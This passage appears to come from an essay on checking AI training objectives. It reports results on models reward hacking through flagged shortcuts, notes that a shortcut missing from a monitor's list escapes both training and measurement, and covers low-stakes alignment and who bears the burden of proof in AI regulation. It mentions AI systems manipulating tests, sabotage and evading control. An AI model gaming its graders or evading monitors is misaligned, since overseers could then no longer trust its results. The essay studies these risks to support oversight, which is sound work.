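The team then added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for shortcuts like these. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examined new attempts, and the team added recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three benchmarks.

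| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model passed less often, but far more of its successes appeared to be honest, so an auditor who looked only at the overall pass rate would have preferred the wrong model.

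This result relies on the same monitor for both the training penalty and the identification of clean successes. If the model had learned a trick that wasn't on the monitor's list, both the training and the final measurement would have missed it. Updating the list reduces this risk, but scoring the model with graders not used in its training would be a better test.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a separate panel of graders to check a model trained with a weak grader on medical answers. Of the criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy, the panel rejected about 39% near the start of training and about 64% by the end. A stronger training grader reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

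Revisions can also make a grader worse. The Qwen team tried five versions of the instructions for an AI judge of large programs. With the fourth, the judge picked the best candidate 67.4% of the time. The fifth added more detailed rules, and the figure fell to 59.6%.

The evidence supports revising graders like these, but it doesn't show that every fixed objective eventually fails. The bound on poker opponents holds no matter how strong an opponent becomes. The paper also calls reward hacking inevitable and cites Skalse and colleagues, but their theorem shows only that reversals exist, not that training will find a harmful one.

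In an online discussion of *The Verification Horizon*, a commenter writing as one of its authors says that each hack shows where the score and the intention diverge. A hack during training may waste only some computation, but after deployment it may harm people before the designers learn about it.

### Making mistakes recoverable

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* considers situations in which any small number of decisions matters little. If a system behaves badly, people collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. They can therefore judge decisions as they arise instead of anticipating every difficult one.

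Christiano puts this in mathematical terms. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, *k* the delay before retraining takes account of it, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

ρ*k*√*T*

For the cleaning robot, the worst day is worth 13 points less than the best. If the designers can retrain it after every day, and we set the constant to 1, the bound for 300 days is 13 × √300, or about 225 points, which is 0.75 points a day. If retraining takes a week to catch up, the bound rises to 5.3 points a day, most of the 8 points that cleaning is worth. The average loss shrinks as *T* grows, but the bound is of little use if one decision could destroy the office.

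The guarantee has been proved only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, though Christiano gives reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. It also assumes that the retraining uses a good objective. If that objective rewards the hidden mess, more data won't help. When stakes are low, people don't need to rule out every exploit in advance, but they must still be able to recognize the harm in what the system has done.

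They also need a smaller universal claim, that no strategy can do lasting damage, including to the training process itself, before retraining can stop it. The claim covers a limited period, and designers can help make it true by restricting what the system can reach. In the earlier calculation, these restrictions lower *L*, while proofs and searches lower the estimated chance of an exploit.

Christiano warns that a world in which every change is small and slow could still be dangerous. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things can deteriorate in many small steps, none of which looks worth reversing. A later commenter is more optimistic and thinks existing techniques are good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved. Even if that is right, it doesn't resolve the cases in which a single failure is unacceptable.

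Some current proposals would add a waiting period to allow time to recover from flaws. Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a more capable model may help to improve future models, and Anthropic plans to test a wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This would give people more time to notice a flaw before it affects the next model, but it only helps if somebody can find the flaw in that time.

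### Who has to show what

When nobody has found an exploit in the objective or proved that it has none, the burden of proof determines whether the system can be deployed. It can be deployed if the government bears the burden, but not if the developer does.

Much of the burden should fall on developers, because they choose the grader and can pick one that comes with an argument for its safety. They should supply that argument and give independent attackers enough access to try to refute it. The more harm a mistake could do, the stronger the argument should be.

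Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, asks for strong arguments instead of proofs. For example, it recommends that developers argue their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but says it "cannot make guarantees", because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

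Parts of the policy are as specific as a good clearance should be. Its section on new biological and chemical weapons describes a "well-resourced" team as, for example, one with millions of dollars and people with recent PhDs from top programs. Anthropic also wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty program combined.

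Other parts of the policy show how a clearance can expire. According to the policy, an early argument against sabotage may rest mainly on what the models can't yet do, and such an argument weakens as they improve. The policy also allows one analysis to cover a broad category of models. That makes sense if its reasoning applies to all of them, but a search that finds no exploit using one model provides little evidence about a stronger one.

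Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to following its recommendations for the industry, and wants third parties to judge whether developers' arguments are adequate. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

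US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 to require developers of the largest models to take part in government testing before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. With that access, a search that found no exploit would be much stronger evidence that none exists.

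A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in 2026 puts more of the burden on the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

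Requiring the government to show that a risk is foreseeable and imminent could work for a danger that someone can demonstrate in time. It is poorly suited to an exploit that nobody has found, or whose harm takes a year to appear, because the government would have trouble showing either. A failed search for exploits offers the least reassurance in these cases when the possible loss is very large.

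Amodei's November outline would shift some of the burden back to developers. According to InfoCom, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the rules would allow training or use to be blocked if a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards hadn't improved to match. No one would have to find an exploit first. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm, so passing the tests wouldn't protect them if the testers had missed something.
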